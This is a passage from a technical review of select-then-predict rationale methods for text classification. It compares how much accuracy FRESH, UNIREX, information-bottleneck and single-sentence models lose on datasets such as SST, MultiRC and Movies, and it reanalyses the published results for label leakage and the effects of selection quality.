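L = L<sub>c</sub> + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> α<sub>i</sub> (log α<sub>i</sub> − log σ<sub>i</sub>)

L<sub>c</sub> is the ordinary classification loss, α<sub>i</sub> is the attention weight of token i, and σ<sub>i</sub> is its TextRank score, scaled so the scores add up to one. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they agree and grows as they differ more. The weight λ was 0.001 or 0.0001, so this term pushes attention only weakly toward the TextRank scores.

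As a control, they gave every token the same score instead of its TextRank score. This pushes the support model towards spreading its attention evenly, which should make attention a worse guide to important words. The table gives the scores of the FRESH predictors, again with top-k selection.

| Dataset | Ordinary support model | With TextRank scores | With equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
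| AG News | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| MultiRC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| SemEval | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

On the two sets of short opinionated texts, SST and SemEval, the TextRank scores removed about half of the accuracy loss. The support models had become no better at classifying full texts, so the gain came from the choice of words. The rationales were as short as before, but their words were more useful to a predictor of the same kind. Therefore, at least four of the eight points lost on SST, and five of the ten lost on SemEval, can't be due to the rationales' length.

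On AG News and MultiRC, neither TextRank nor equal scores made much difference. With contiguous selection, equal scores lowered the result on AG News from 0.90 to 0.89. On MultiRC they reached 0.71, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary support model and 0.67 for the TextRank version. The selection under equal scores is not random, because the extractor still keeps the words with the most attention, and the classification loss still shapes the small differences in attention that remain. But it does handicap the model, as the drops on Evidence Inference and SemEval confirm.

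In a second experiment, Chrysostomou and Aletras deleted words from the full text in order of importance, 5% at a time, until the support model changed its prediction. On MultiRC, this took an average of 40% of the words with ordinary attention scores and 19% with the TextRank penalty, compared with 44% when words were deleted in random order. The new scores were therefore much better at finding the words the support model depended on, but the FRESH predictor scored 0.75 with either set of scores.

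Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that some of these tasks are relatively easy. That fits AG News but seems doubtful for MultiRC, where the full-input model gets about a quarter of the answers wrong. It seems more likely that many different selections from a MultiRC passage work about equally well, or that the predictor gets much of the answer from the question, which it always receives in full. Either way, a small loss of accuracy on these two datasets is weak evidence of an extractor's quality. Since FRESH uses accuracy to distinguish good selections from bad ones, SST and SemEval are better for comparing extractors, because a poor choice of words lowers the score on those datasets.

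### UNIREX and two harder tasks

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) found much larger drops in performance in *UNIREX*, where FRESH was a baseline for their own method. Their encoder was BigBird, a Transformer that accepts up to 4,096 tokens, so even long film reviews fit in whole. Besides three familiar datasets, they used e-SNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions that require common sense. The scores are accuracy for SST and CoS-E and macro F1 for the others, in percent.

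| Dataset | Full-input model | FRESH | Accuracy price (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 95.3 | 94.0 | 1.3 |
| MultiRC | 69.8 | 64.5 | 5.3 |
| SST | 93.8 | 78.8 | 15.0 |
| e-SNLI | 90.8 | 72.9 | 17.9 |
| CoS-E | 63.6 | 24.8 | 38.8 |

Chan and colleagues conclude that faithfulness by construction greatly reduces task performance, nearly the opposite of what Jain and colleagues concluded. The two studies agree closely on Movies and MultiRC. The disagreement comes from SST and the two new tasks, and partly from how Chan and colleagues ran the pipeline.

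Chan and colleagues report averages over three seeds and five rationale lengths, from 1% to 50% of the text. Five percent of an SST sentence is a single word, and 1% is less than a word, so their 15-point loss on SST doesn't contradict the loss of eight or nine points that other researchers found at 20%. Their importance scores were also rough. They used integrated gradients, which add up a model's gradients at several steps between a blank input and the real one, but took three steps instead of the usual 50 to save computing time. When they checked this on SST, deleting the highest-scoring words lowered the full-input model's confidence by 0.12 with three steps and by 0.27 with 50. Better scores would probably have reduced the accuracy loss.

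FRESH scored 24.8% on CoS-E. The example question in the paper has five possible answers, so guessing would score about 20%. Chan and colleagues describe the input as the question joined to one candidate answer, and the extractor as scoring every token of the input. If the extractor could drop the candidate answer, the predictor often couldn't know which answer it was judging. Jain and colleagues prevented this by always passing on the question and answer in full. The 38.8-point loss may therefore reflect the set-up more than anything about common sense.

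Some predictors may have failed to train. Chan and colleagues also ran a version of FRESH whose extractor had learned from human-marked rationales and whose selections matched them closely. Its score fell to 74.8 on Movies and to 38.4 on MultiRC, where a classifier that always gives the more common answer would score about 36. The predictor probably got stuck on one label in most runs, since the passages people marked as evidence are unlikely to contain almost no information about the answer.

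UNIREX loses little accuracy. It trains a classifier and an extractor together, but the classifier still reads the whole text, and extra penalties push it to depend on the words that the extractor highlights. The version with two separate encoders matched the full-input model on SST and lost between 0.3 and 2.3 points on the other four datasets. However, UNIREX doesn't guarantee that only the highlighted words directly influence the prediction, and researchers disagree about the tests that measure how much the other words do. Select-then-predict pipelines lose accuracy because they hide the rest of the text from the classifier, so a developer who is content with highlighted words that pass such tests doesn't have to accept that loss.

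### Why film reviews are cheap and single sentences are not

The order of the tasks is the same in all three studies, though the amounts differ. Accuracy falls little on film reviews and news topics but a lot on single sentences of opinion. Length is part of the reason, since 30% of a film review is about 220 tokens and 20% of an SST sentence is three. But AG News items are also short, and about six tokens are enough to keep the loss between one and three points.

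News topics remain recognisable after extraction because almost every part of a news item points to the same label. One item in AG News reports that Google shares will debut on the Nasdaq after an initial public offering that raised $1.67 billion. In Chrysostomou and Aletras' experiment, the ordinary support model and the one trained with TextRank scores led to different snippets of this sentence, but either snippet was enough to identify it as business news.

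Long reviews have the same kind of redundancy, spread over more words. Suppose each evaluative word in a review has an 80% chance of pointing to the correct label, independently of the others, and the predictor goes with the majority. Accuracy is then 80% with one word, about 90% with three and about 99% with eleven. Extra words help less in real reviews because misleading words cluster, as when a writer spends a paragraph on a film's one strength. Still, a rationale of 220 tokens has room for dozens of evaluative words, so the extractor can miss many others without harm.

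The sentiment of an SST sentence may depend on a single word. In an example from Chan and colleagues, "these are names to remember, in order to avoid them in the future", the human annotators marked only "avoid". Any three words that include "avoid" are probably enough to classify the sentence correctly, whereas "names", "remember" and "future" sound like praise. A 20% rationale has room for the deciding word, so the length loss is small, but if the extractor misses that word, the selection loss is total. This is consistent with the TextRank scores, which recovered half of the lost accuracy on SST without lengthening the rationale. Chrysostomou and Aletras found that the kinds of words that had gained weight there were adjectives and adverbs.

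Negation and contrast make the task harder because the rationale may have to include two or three particular words at once. "Not" is useless without the word it negates, and in a sentence that praises the acting but condemns the film, the "but" marks which half counts. This probably explains much of the accuracy lost on SST, but none of these studies sorted the sentences by whether they contain a negation or a contrast, so the exact share is unknown. The same reasoning applies to e-SNLI. For example, the predictor may need "sleeping" from one sentence and "running" from the other to find that they contradict each other, and a rationale that keeps only one of those words loses the contradiction. Chan and colleagues averaged over lengths, so their 17.9 points can't be used to work out how often this happens at any particular length.

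SemEval's neutral label adds another difficulty. A tweet is neutral if no part of it expresses an opinion, and four words extracted from a twenty-word tweet can't show that about the other sixteen. The predictor can only infer neutrality from the extractor's failure to find anything better to pass on. This is a form of label leakage, and more of it would help the pipeline here.

Leakage may also explain some of the small accuracy losses, since a film review reduced to words that agree with the support model's prediction would look more one-sided than the original. The loss on SST limits how much leakage there could be on that task. The support model gets about 90% of the sentences right from the full text, so if the extracted words conveyed its prediction in a form the predictor could use, the predictor would lose almost no accuracy, even with only three words. FRESH predictors got only 81%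 to 83%, or 87% with TextRank, so the extracted words often fail to convey the support model's prediction.

Evidence Inference lies in between. An abstract usually states each result in one sentence, and a rationale of 35 tokens has room for one sentence, so the loss in accuracy should depend heavily on how well the extractor picks it. In an example from Chrysostomou and Aletras, a trial of the painkiller fentanyl, the TextRank version selected the sentence reporting that fentanyl significantly reduced pain scores. The ordinary version selected the sentence stating the aim of the study, which doesn't indicate the result, yet it lost no accuracy over the whole test set. The example may not be typical, but it also raises the question of how much could be predicted from the prompt.

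### What the question gives away

Besides the rationale, the predictor always receives the question and proposed answer for MultiRC (about 18 tokens) and the prompt for Evidence Inference (about 16 tokens). Measuring what the rationale contributes would require training another classifier on these tokens alone.

Neither Jain and colleagues nor Chrysostomou and Aletras report such a run. Lehman and colleagues' small network, which did better on the prompt alone, had to process full articles, so that result doesn't apply to short abstracts and SciBERT.

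The existing scores allow a rough estimate of how much the passage contributes. A predictor that receives the question, the answer and some text can ignore the text, so with good training it should score at least as well as one that receives only the question and answer. (Distracting text can break this rule, as it seems to have done for Lehman and colleagues.) The lowest score among Chrysostomou and Aletras' MultiRC predictors was 0.67, with the TextRank version and contiguous selection. If the rule holds, a predictor given only the question and answer would score no more than about 0.67, and reading the whole passage adds at least nine points to reach 0.76. The top-k rationales, at 0.75, would then preserve nearly all of what the passage contributes, which the one-point drop alone could not show.

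In Jain and colleagues' experiment on MultiRC, the full-input model scored 0.68, and all four versions of FRESH and both versions of Lei and colleagues' method scored between 0.62 and 0.67. By the same reasoning, reading the passage may have added as little as six points to the full-input model's score, which would leave much less accuracy for the pipelines to preserve. Attention with top-k scored five points below the full-input model.

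The limit is looser for Evidence Inference. The lowest score was 0.78, when the support model had learned to spread its attention evenly, and the full-input model scored 0.82. The abstract therefore adds at least four points over the prompt alone. It may add far more, since even badly chosen words from an abstract can include a result, but measuring how much would require a classifier trained only on the prompt.

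## Experiments that vary the length, unit and method of selection

Most of the accuracy losses reported so far were measured at a single rationale length per dataset. Measuring the effect of length requires retraining the predictor at each length. Jain and colleagues tested two lengths per dataset, using the best versions of FRESH and of Lei and colleagues' joint method. They expected longer rationales to give better predictions, and concluded that FRESH remains effective even with shorter ones. Two lengths are too few to show where additional words stop helping. The joint method also needed a new search for its penalty weights when the length changed, whereas FRESH needs only a different k and a newly trained predictor.

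### Setting a target length

Paranjape and colleagues varied rationale length on FEVER, a dataset in which the model decides whether a Wikipedia document supports or refutes a claim. Their joint system selects whole sentences, and they retrained it for different target lengths. Accuracy rose as the rationales became longer, but agreement with the human-marked rationales fell because annotators had marked little of each document.

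The system is based on the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing an input while keeping what it reveals about something else, here the label. The builder sets π, the share of sentences expected to matter, for example 0.2. For each sentence j, the extractor produces a probability p<sub>j</sub> of keeping it. Training samples a selection from these probabilities, has the predictor read only the selected sentences, and minimises

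L = E[−log q(y | kept sentences)] + β Σ<sub>j</sub> KL(p<sub>j</sub> ‖ π)

In the first term, q is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label y, so the term is large when the kept sentences lead to a wrong or hesitant prediction. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the extractor's probability and the target, with β as its weight:

KL(p<sub>j</sub> ‖ π) = p<sub>j</sub> log(p<sub>j</sub>/π) + (1 − p<sub>j</sub>) log((1 − p<sub>j</sub>)/(1 − π))

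With π at 0.2, the divergence is zero for a sentence that the extractor keeps with probability 0.2. It is 0.22 for a sentence that the extractor is certain to drop and 1.61 for one that it is certain to keep. Keeping a sentence adds about seven times as much to the penalty as dropping it, so the extractor learns to keep a sentence only if doing so improves the prediction enough to offset the larger penalty.

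Earlier joint methods penalise each kept unit. As a baseline, Paranjape and colleagues used a version that penalises only the excess over the target, but it often kept far less than the target. It kept 4% of the sentences instead of 20% on BoolQ, and 11% instead of 25% on MultiRC. The information bottleneck system kept 22% on BoolQ and 26% on MultiRC. For the accuracy comparison, all the systems kept exactly the target share of sentences at test time.

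The scores below are averages over five seeds of weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its size. The last column gives the loss in F1 when human-marked rationales for a quarter of the training texts also guided the extractor.

| Dataset | Sentences kept | Full-input model | Information bottleneck | Accuracy price (points) | Price with some human marks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
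| FEVER | 20% | 89.5 | 84.7 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| MultiRC | 25% | 66.8 | 62.1 | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| Movies | 40% | 91.0 | 84.0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| BoolQ | 20% | 65.6 | 65.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 20% | 52.1 | 46.3 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Paranjape and colleagues say their system comes within 0.5% to 10% of the full-input model. These percentages are relative, and the loss on Evidence Inference falls slightly outside the range, at 5.8 points out of 52.1, or 11%. On Movies, the system lost seven points while keeping 40% of the sentences, whereas the best versions of FRESH lost one point while keeping 30% of the words. A system can evidently lose more accuracy with a longer rationale if it selects the rationale badly or learns less from it.

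The last column supports this. The human marks removed most of the accuracy loss on FEVER and MultiRC, even though the share of sentences selected stayed the same. Most of the original loss there was therefore selection loss, possibly with some learning loss, since the extractor and predictor were trained together. The marks helped much less on Movies and made results worse on BoolQ. On Evidence Inference, every model read only a preselected window of each article, and only 51.8% of these windows contained any marked evidence, so better selection within the window could achieve little.

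Paranjape and colleagues also trained a version without a length penalty and cut its rationales to the target length only at test time. It scored below the information bottleneck system on all five datasets, for example 78.2 against 84.0 on Movies. They suggest that the length penalty prevents overfitting. This version's predictor was also trained on longer rationales than it received at test time, which may explain some of the difference.

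### Percentages, word counts and flexible lengths

The number of words may be a better guide than the percentage to how much the predictor can read, because the texts differ so much in length. In a study mainly about new domains, Chrysostomou and Aletras trained HardKuma, the joint method by Bastings and colleagues, with small recurrent networks. HardKuma learns the rationale length during training, though its settings influence the result. It kept 57% of the average SST sentence, 7% of the average Yelp restaurant review and 2% of the average IMDB film review. At average lengths of 17, 153 and 247 tokens, that is roughly 10, 11 and 5 tokens. The largest share is about thirty times the smallest, while the largest token count is only a little over twice the smallest. The SST figure is uncertain because the share varied widely between the five runs.

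A fixed percentage also ignores differences between texts in the same dataset. One film review may give its verdict in two words, while another needs a whole paragraph. Jain and colleagues allowed for such differences by setting a word budget for a whole dataset. They gave each text a minimum share, then assigned the rest to the highest-scoring words in any text. With top-k selection, this changed the predictor's score by at most 1.4 points in either direction. With contiguous spans, it lowered the score in all ten comparisons, by 0.4 to 4.3 points. They report no significant difference overall, but by their own tests, five of these ten drops were significant at the 5% level.

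Scores from different texts may not be comparable enough for the texts to share a budget. The attention weights within a text add up to about one, so the average word in a short text has a higher weight than the average word in a long text. A shared budget would favour the short texts. This could be worse for contiguous spans, because a very short span is more likely to miss a deciding phrase than the same number of scattered words.

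Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, chose the length separately for each text, without comparing scores across texts. They masked the highest-scoring word, then the top two, and so on up to the usual fixed length. On long texts, they moved in steps of 2% to save time. At each step they recorded how far the model's output probabilities moved from those for the full text, and they kept the length that produced the largest shift. The average rationale shrank from 20% to 16% of the text on SST and AG News, from 20% to 15% on MultiRC, and from 10% to 7% on Evidence Inference.

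One example is the SST sentence "It's just incredibly dull". With the rationale length fixed at 20%, attention scores selected only "incredibly", which could just as well introduce praise. When the length could vary up to 40% and the importance method could also vary, the rationale became "incredibly dull".

Chrysostomou and Aletras wanted to explain an existing full-text model, so they did not train predictors on the flexible rationales, and the effect on accuracy is unknown. Instead, they measured sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which is how far the probability of the model's prediction falls when the rationale is removed from the text. Flexible lengths raised comprehensiveness in about half of their comparisons with fixed lengths, by up to 50%. But the procedure picks the length at which masking the rationale changes the output most, which is nearly the same quantity, so some gain was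 nearly guaranteed. Sufficiency, which depends on the words a predictor would still have, fell in most comparisons, by up to 30%.

Choosing the importance method for each text had a larger effect than choosing the length. On MultiRC, with top-k selection, flexible lengths raised comprehensiveness from 0.42 to 0.46, and choosing among six importance methods raised it to 0.59. This gain has the same built-in advantage, and sufficiency fell from 0.12 to 0.09.

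### One sentence at a time

Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, tested how well a model can classify a document from a single sentence. Their BERT model reads each sentence separately, together with the claim or question if there is one, and scores every possible label. The highest score is the model's confidence in that sentence. At test time, the sentence with the highest confidence becomes the rationale, and its highest-scoring label becomes the prediction.

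The model learns which sentences to trust from the labels alone. If c<sub>i</sub> is the confidence in sentence i and l<sub>i</sub> is the loss when the model predicts from that sentence, training minimises

Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> l<sub>i</sub>, with w<sub>i</sub> = exp(c<sub>i</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(c<sub>j</sub>/τ)

The weights add up to one, so the model cannot give every sentence zero weight. It can reduce the total only by predicting better or by moving weight to sentences that lead to the correct label. The constant τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on a few sentences.

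One network both selects and predicts, so this is not a select-then-predict pipeline as defined here. The rationale is still faithful by construction, since the label depends only on the chosen sentence and the claim or question. The design also rules out the crude codes from the toy example, because no component reads the whole document and so none can classify the full text and encode the label in its choice of sentence.

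The scores are macro F1, averaged over three seeds.

| Dataset | BERT on the full text | One sentence, trained on labels only | One sentence, trained on labels and human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.2 | 90.1 | 90.7 |
| MultiRC | 67.3 | 65.2 | 67.4 |
| Movies | 90.1 | 53.3 | 85.6 |

For 99% of the training claims in FEVER, the annotators found a single sentence that was enough to judge the claim, so the tiny loss in accuracy is plausible. Both models also get some of their accuracy from the wording of the claim, which they receive in full. On a test set designed to remove such clues, full-text BERT fell to 64.5 and the single-sentence model scored 65.1.

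The small loss on MultiRC is more surprising, because its human-marked rationales always contain at least two sentences. Glockner and colleagues explain it by showing that BERT makes little use of combinations of sentences even when it has the full text. They sorted the test items by how many of three single-sentence models answered them correctly. Full-text BERT scored 93.3 on the items that all three answered correctly and 11.8 on those that none did. A simple classifier that used only the number of words one sentence shared with the question and the answer scored 58.1 on the whole test set, compared with 36.3 for always giving the more common label. Restricting the predictor to part of a MultiRC passage lowers the score only slightly, partly because the full-text model also fails at the questions that require more of the text.

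On Movies, the single-sentence model did little better than guessing. It recognised 93% of the negative reviews in the development set but only 32% of the positive ones. Glockner and colleagues attribute this mainly to the way reviewers write, and partly to the small number of long training texts. One negative review praises the actors and a subplot for four sentences, then says that the film "ultimately fails". During training, the model has to predict "negative" from the praise as well. It can learn that praise sometimes indicates a bad review, or to give clear praise less weight, and both make positive reviews harder to recognise.

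A single sentence can still be enough for most reviews. When human marks guided its training, the same model scored 85.6 while still seeing only one sentence at test time. At least 32 of the 37 lost points were therefore due to what the model had learned from the labels rather than the length of the rationale. The information bottleneck system of Paranjape and colleagues made a similar mistake when selecting up to 40% of the sentences. It classified a negative review of the sequel to *Babe* as positive based on sentences that praised the first film.

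### Five ways of scoring the words

Unlike the single-sentence model, the support model in FRESH can use the reviewer's conclusion when it scores the words. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested how much the choice of importance method matters in this design, using BERT for both the support model and the predictor. Their six datasets were SST, IMDB, Yelp and three sets of Amazon reviews, covering digital music, pantry products and musical instruments. The Amazon datasets have three labels (negative, neutral and positive), and the others have two.

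The five methods score the same support model in different ways. Plain attention uses the attention weights α<sub>i</sub>. Scaled attention multiplies each weight by the gradient of the predicted label's score with respect to that weight:

score<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> × ∂ŷ/∂α<sub>i</sub>

One method gives a word a high score if the model attends to it and more attention to it would strengthen the prediction. Input-times-gradient multiplies each word's vector by its gradient. The other two methods are integrated gradients, which Chan and colleagues also used, and DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a blank input.

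The table gives the macro F1 of predictors trained on top-k rationales, averaged over five seeds.

| Dataset | Rationale length | Full-input model | Scaled attention | DeepLift | Plain attention | Integrated gradients | Input-times-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20%, about 3 tokens | 90.1 | 87.7 | 84.4 | 81.1 | 76.8 | 76.3 |
| IMDB | 2%, about 5 tokens | 91.1 | 87.9 | 87.2 | 80.4 | 59.7 | 59.8 |
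| Yelp | 10%, about 15 tokens | 96.9 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 90.4 | 71.9 | 70.5 |
| Digital music | 20%, about 8 tokens | 70.6 | 66.1 | 65.8 | 63.4 | 65.8 (doubtful) | 51.9 |
| Pantry products | 20%, about 5 tokens | 70.2 | 67.3 | 67.2 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 48.6 |
| Musical instruments | 20%, about 13 tokens | 71.5 | 69.8 | 69.7 | 62.1 | 48.6 | 45.6 |

The doubtful figure repeats DeepLift's average and standard deviation exactly, so it is probably a copying error.

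With the same number of words, accuracy fell by an average of 2.9 points for scaled attention, 3.8 for DeepLift, 8.4 for plain attention and 23.0 for input-times-gradient. Chrysostomou and Aletras did not train a predictor on randomly chosen words, a comparison that would have shown whether the weakest methods select anything useful on IMDB, where guessing scores about 50.

On SST, plain attention lost nine points, as it did in the FRESH experiments, but scaled attention lost only 2.4. At least 6.6 of the nine points were therefore not due to the length of the selection. This is more than the four points recovered with TextRank scores. Three well-chosen tokens are enough to classify nearly as many SST sentences correctly as the full text. With scaled attention, selection loses no more accuracy on these single sentences than on film reviews cut to five tokens.

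The IMDB result looks almost too good next to the single-sentence model's failure on Movies. IMDB has 20,000 training reviews and Movies only 1,600, which explains some of the difference. Label leakage could explain some of it too, because scaled attention favours words that are evidence for the label the support model predicted. However, integrated gradients and input-times-gradient also use the predicted label and did badly, so using it does not guarantee a useful leak. Chrysostomou and Aletras did not test the rationales for leakage.

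The pipeline can also be less well calibrated than the full-input model, which macro F1 does not measure. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was higher with scaled attention than for the full-input model on all six datasets, rising from 4.4 to 7.6 points on SST and from 4.7 to 8.2 on IMDB. Rationales containing only words that support one class could make the predictor overconfident on doubtful cases. But the predictors also trained for five passes over the data and the full-input models for three, and longer training can itself make a classifier overconfident. Anyone who uses the confidence scores to decide which predictions to check should recalibrate the predictor first.

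### Scattered words or readable spans

Contiguous spans are easier to read than scattered words, but they reduced the score for most importance methods. Over the six datasets, the average drop was 2.5 points for scaled attention, 4.6 for plain attention and 6.4 for DeepLift. With scaled attention, the drop ranged from 0.3 points on digital music to 4.7 on IMDB. The words that decide the label in IMDB reviews may be far apart, so that a five-token span can cover only one group of them.

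Input-times-gradient improved on every dataset when it selected a span, by 4.8 points on average and by 11.3 on Yelp. The gradients that Jain and colleagues used also did better with spans on four of their five datasets. When a method's scores are noisy, the highest single scores are often accidents, and adding up the scores over a span evens out some of the noise. The predictor may also learn more from a span, even a badly placed one. Chrysostomou and Aletras report the same improvement for integrated gradients, but their figures for it are identical to DeepLift's on all six datasets, so they cannot support the claim.

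Spans therefore suit noisy importance scores, while a builder with better scores has to weigh readability against a few points of accuracy. When Paranjape and colleagues selected words instead of sentences, their system scored 93.5 rather than 84.0 on Movies, and 65.6 rather than 62.1 on MultiRC. This comparison is less clear because they also added a recurrent network to BERT for the word-level version.

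### Predicting the price without training a predictor

Finding the best combination of method, length and unit by trial means training a new predictor for each one. Using sufficiency and comprehensiveness as guides would take much less computation, because they need only the support model. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested whether these measures rank the five importance methods in the same order as the predictors' scores do. For each measure, they calculated the rank correlation on 18 combinations of training and test data, six of which used the same dataset for both. Only four of the 36 coefficients were statistically significant, and only one of these came from a test on the training dataset's own domain. They conclude that neither measure can serve as an early indicator of predictor performance.

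This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the test supports. With only five methods to rank, a coefficient has to reach about 0.9 to be significant. When the training and test data came from the same dataset, the coefficients for sufficiency were 0.97 on SST, 0.82 on Yelp, 0.79 on musical instruments and 0.69 on IMDB, so sufficiency may well be informative on these four. The coefficient was 0.16 on pantry products and −0.11 on digital music, though the digital music figure depends on the doubtful score in the table.

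The forecast can be badly wrong, as it was for Pantry products. At the 20% length used for the predictor, DeepLift's rationales did worse than random words on both measures. Their sufficiency was 0.19, compared with 0.27 for random words (higher is better). Yet the predictor trained on DeepLift's rationales scored 67.2, only 0.1 points below the best, probably because five disconnected words are unfamiliar input to the support model but not to the predictor. A builder could use sufficiency to decide which methods to try first, but relying on it alone would risk discarding a good one.

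Changing the support model can also improve the importance scores. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, used the same six datasets and five methods but trained the support model to be less sensitive to small changes in its input. They looked for the slight shift in the word vectors that would alter the output most, and trained the model to keep its output stable under that shift. They also penalised large gradients and trained the attention weights to agree with integrated gradients, both on the full text and after masking the lowest-scoring words. Training took 2.1 times as long.

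On SST, the sufficiency of DeepLift's rationales rose from 0.42 to 0.71, and that of scaled attention from 0.51 to 0.68. Sufficiency does not reliably predict accuracy, so these gains do not establish that the pipelines gave up less accuracy. However, Li and colleagues also trained predictors on the new rationales and report performance comparable to that of full-text models. These datasets left little room for improvement, because scaled attention from an ordinary support model had already come within 1.7 to 4.5 points of full-text performance.

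## Experiments that put people in place of the selector or the predictor

A person can replace either the selector or the predictor in a select-then-predict pipeline. If annotators mark the evidence and a model classifies from their marks, most of the accuracy loss from selection should disappear, and any remaining loss comes from the length limit or the predictor. People can also classify from the extractor's snippets, and their answers show how much usable evidence the snippets contain.

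### Classifying from human-marked rationales

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, compared three ways of using RoBERTa on six datasets. The first used full texts for both training and testing. The second trained on full texts but tested on only the words people had marked. The third used only the marked words for both, like the predictor in a pipeline.

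They expected the full text to win everywhere. On four of the six datasets, at least one of the two rationale-only tests beat it.

| Dataset | Task | Share of text marked | Accuracy on marked words, compared with full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | Is a film review positive or negative? | 11% | Higher |
| FEVER | Does a document support or refute a claim? | 24% | Higher |
| MultiRC | Is a proposed answer true or false? | 23% | Higher |
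| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 25% | Lower without retraining, higher with it |
| SST | Is a sentence positive or negative? | 35% | Lower |
| WikiAttack | Does a comment contain a personal attack? | 19% | Not higher |

The two failures involve datasets with unusual rationales. For SST, people had rated the sentiment of every phrase in each sentence but hadn't marked rationales, so Carton and colleagues used a rule that kept phrases with a stronger rating than any of their parts. For WikiAttack, annotators highlighted personal attacks, so the rationale for a harmless comment is usually empty. Only 1,049 WikiAttack comments had marks, which is little data for training a predictor.

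The text an annotator marks can also be enough for a person but lack something the model needs. In one FEVER example, the claim gives 1997 as the release year of the album *No Way Out*. The annotator marked a sentence that gives the release date but refers to the album only as "it", and left out the sentence with the title. The full-text model's confidence fell sharply when the model received only the marked sentence and the claim.

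In a follow-up study on MultiRC, *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) fine-tuned BERT on full passages, and it scored 68% on them. Without retraining, the same model scored 74% when given only the question and the human-marked sentences. In one passage, Susan invites her five friends to a party, and the story then covers them one by one. The question is how many people she called. A system trained jointly without human marks missed the word "five" and rejected the correct answer, but accepted it when given only the human-marked rationale.

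When the model read only the marked rationales, it answered 26% of the items incorrectly, and it would have answered 27% of those correctly with the full passage. Reading only the rationales therefore changed its answers from right to wrong on about 7% of all items and from wrong to right on about 13%, a net gain of six points.

Label leakage probably doesn't explain this gain. According to DeYoung and colleagues, each MultiRC question has a single rationale, so the same sentences accompany every proposed answer, true or false. The choice of sentences therefore cannot reveal whether a particular answer is true. The model had also never trained on rationales, so it could not have learned to infer labels from which sentences were chosen.

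On e-SNLI, leakage is the likely explanation. Annotators had to mark at least one word in the first sentence if the second followed from it, and at least one in each sentence for a contradiction. For neutral pairs, they could mark words only in the second sentence. A predictor that receives no words from the first sentence can therefore conclude that the pair is neutral without understanding either sentence. When Carton and colleagues trained BERT on both full texts and rationales, its accuracy on e-SNLI rationales was close to 100%, which they attribute to leakage. BERT trained only on full texts lost accuracy on the same rationales, perhaps partly because the input was unfamiliar. They suggest that the true value of the rationales lies between the two results.

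### How good the selection has to be

In the follow-up study, Carton and colleagues also removed random words from the human-marked MultiRC rationales and tested the full-text model on the rest. The model did better on the rationales than on the full passage until about 40% of the rationale words were gone. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. At least on this task, an extractor should therefore keep a sentence when its relevance is uncertain. For FEVER and e-SNLI, a rationale had to retain more than 90% of the marked words to beat the full text.

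The 2020 study had found a similar difference between tasks by removing words in steps of 5% and measuring sufficiency. Sufficiency fell slowly on Movies, SST and WikiAttack, because the marked words contained several pieces of evidence for the same label. It fell quickly on MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI. Carton and colleagues suggest that the marked words in MultiRC and e-SNLI depend on each other, so removing one can make the others useless. The slow decline on Movies and SST fits the small accuracy losses that FRESH showed on film reviews.

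### A clinical study with very short highlights

Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text*, trained models to assign one of 69 primary cancer sites to a pathology report. Specialists had highlighted phrases that supported the diagnosis. These phrases averaged 14 words, in reports of almost 600 words, and the highlights covered about 4% of the text. Metzner and colleagues trained the same model on the highlights alone, on the reports with the highlights removed, and on the complete reports.

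| Training text | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights only | 0.801 | 0.437 |
| Reports without the highlights | 0.881 | 0.553 |
| Complete reports | 0.885 | 0.567 |

All three models read complete reports at test time, so the 8.4-point gap between the first and last rows is not an accuracy loss as defined here. The model in the first row had to apply what it had learned from 14-word phrases to documents about forty times as long, so some of its errors must come from the unfamiliar input. Most of the test reports had no highlights, and a rationale-only test would need to use the 2,446 that did.

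Metzner and colleagues conclude that models rely on a broad range of information in the reports. The middle row supports this, since a model trained without the highlighted words scored within half a point of one trained with them. Most reports probably state or imply the cancer site in several places. But the low score in the first row is weaker evidence, because the input changed.

The highlights also come only from reports that an earlier model got wrong. The registries' software had assigned a diagnosis confidently enough to pass a threshold, and a specialist highlighted evidence only after rejecting that diagnosis. These highlights may therefore be less typical of their cancer site than highlights from ordinary reports.

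### Explanations in free text

Some tasks require knowledge that is not in the text, so no selection of words can contain all the evidence. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) studies explanations that people wrote in their own words. These are not rationales in the sense used here, but the experiment has the same structure. One model predicts the label from the explanation alone, and another also receives the original input. Both are 220-million-parameter versions of T5, a text-generating Transformer.

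In one CoS-E example, the question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. The options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the written explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. The explanation-only model receives the explanation and the options but not the question.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The scores for the input alone follow from differences that Wiegreffe and colleagues report.

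| Dataset | Input only | Human explanation only | Input and human explanation | Machine-written explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 91.0 | 97.7 | 98.7 | 89.1 |
| CoS-E, three options | 69.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | 53.5 |
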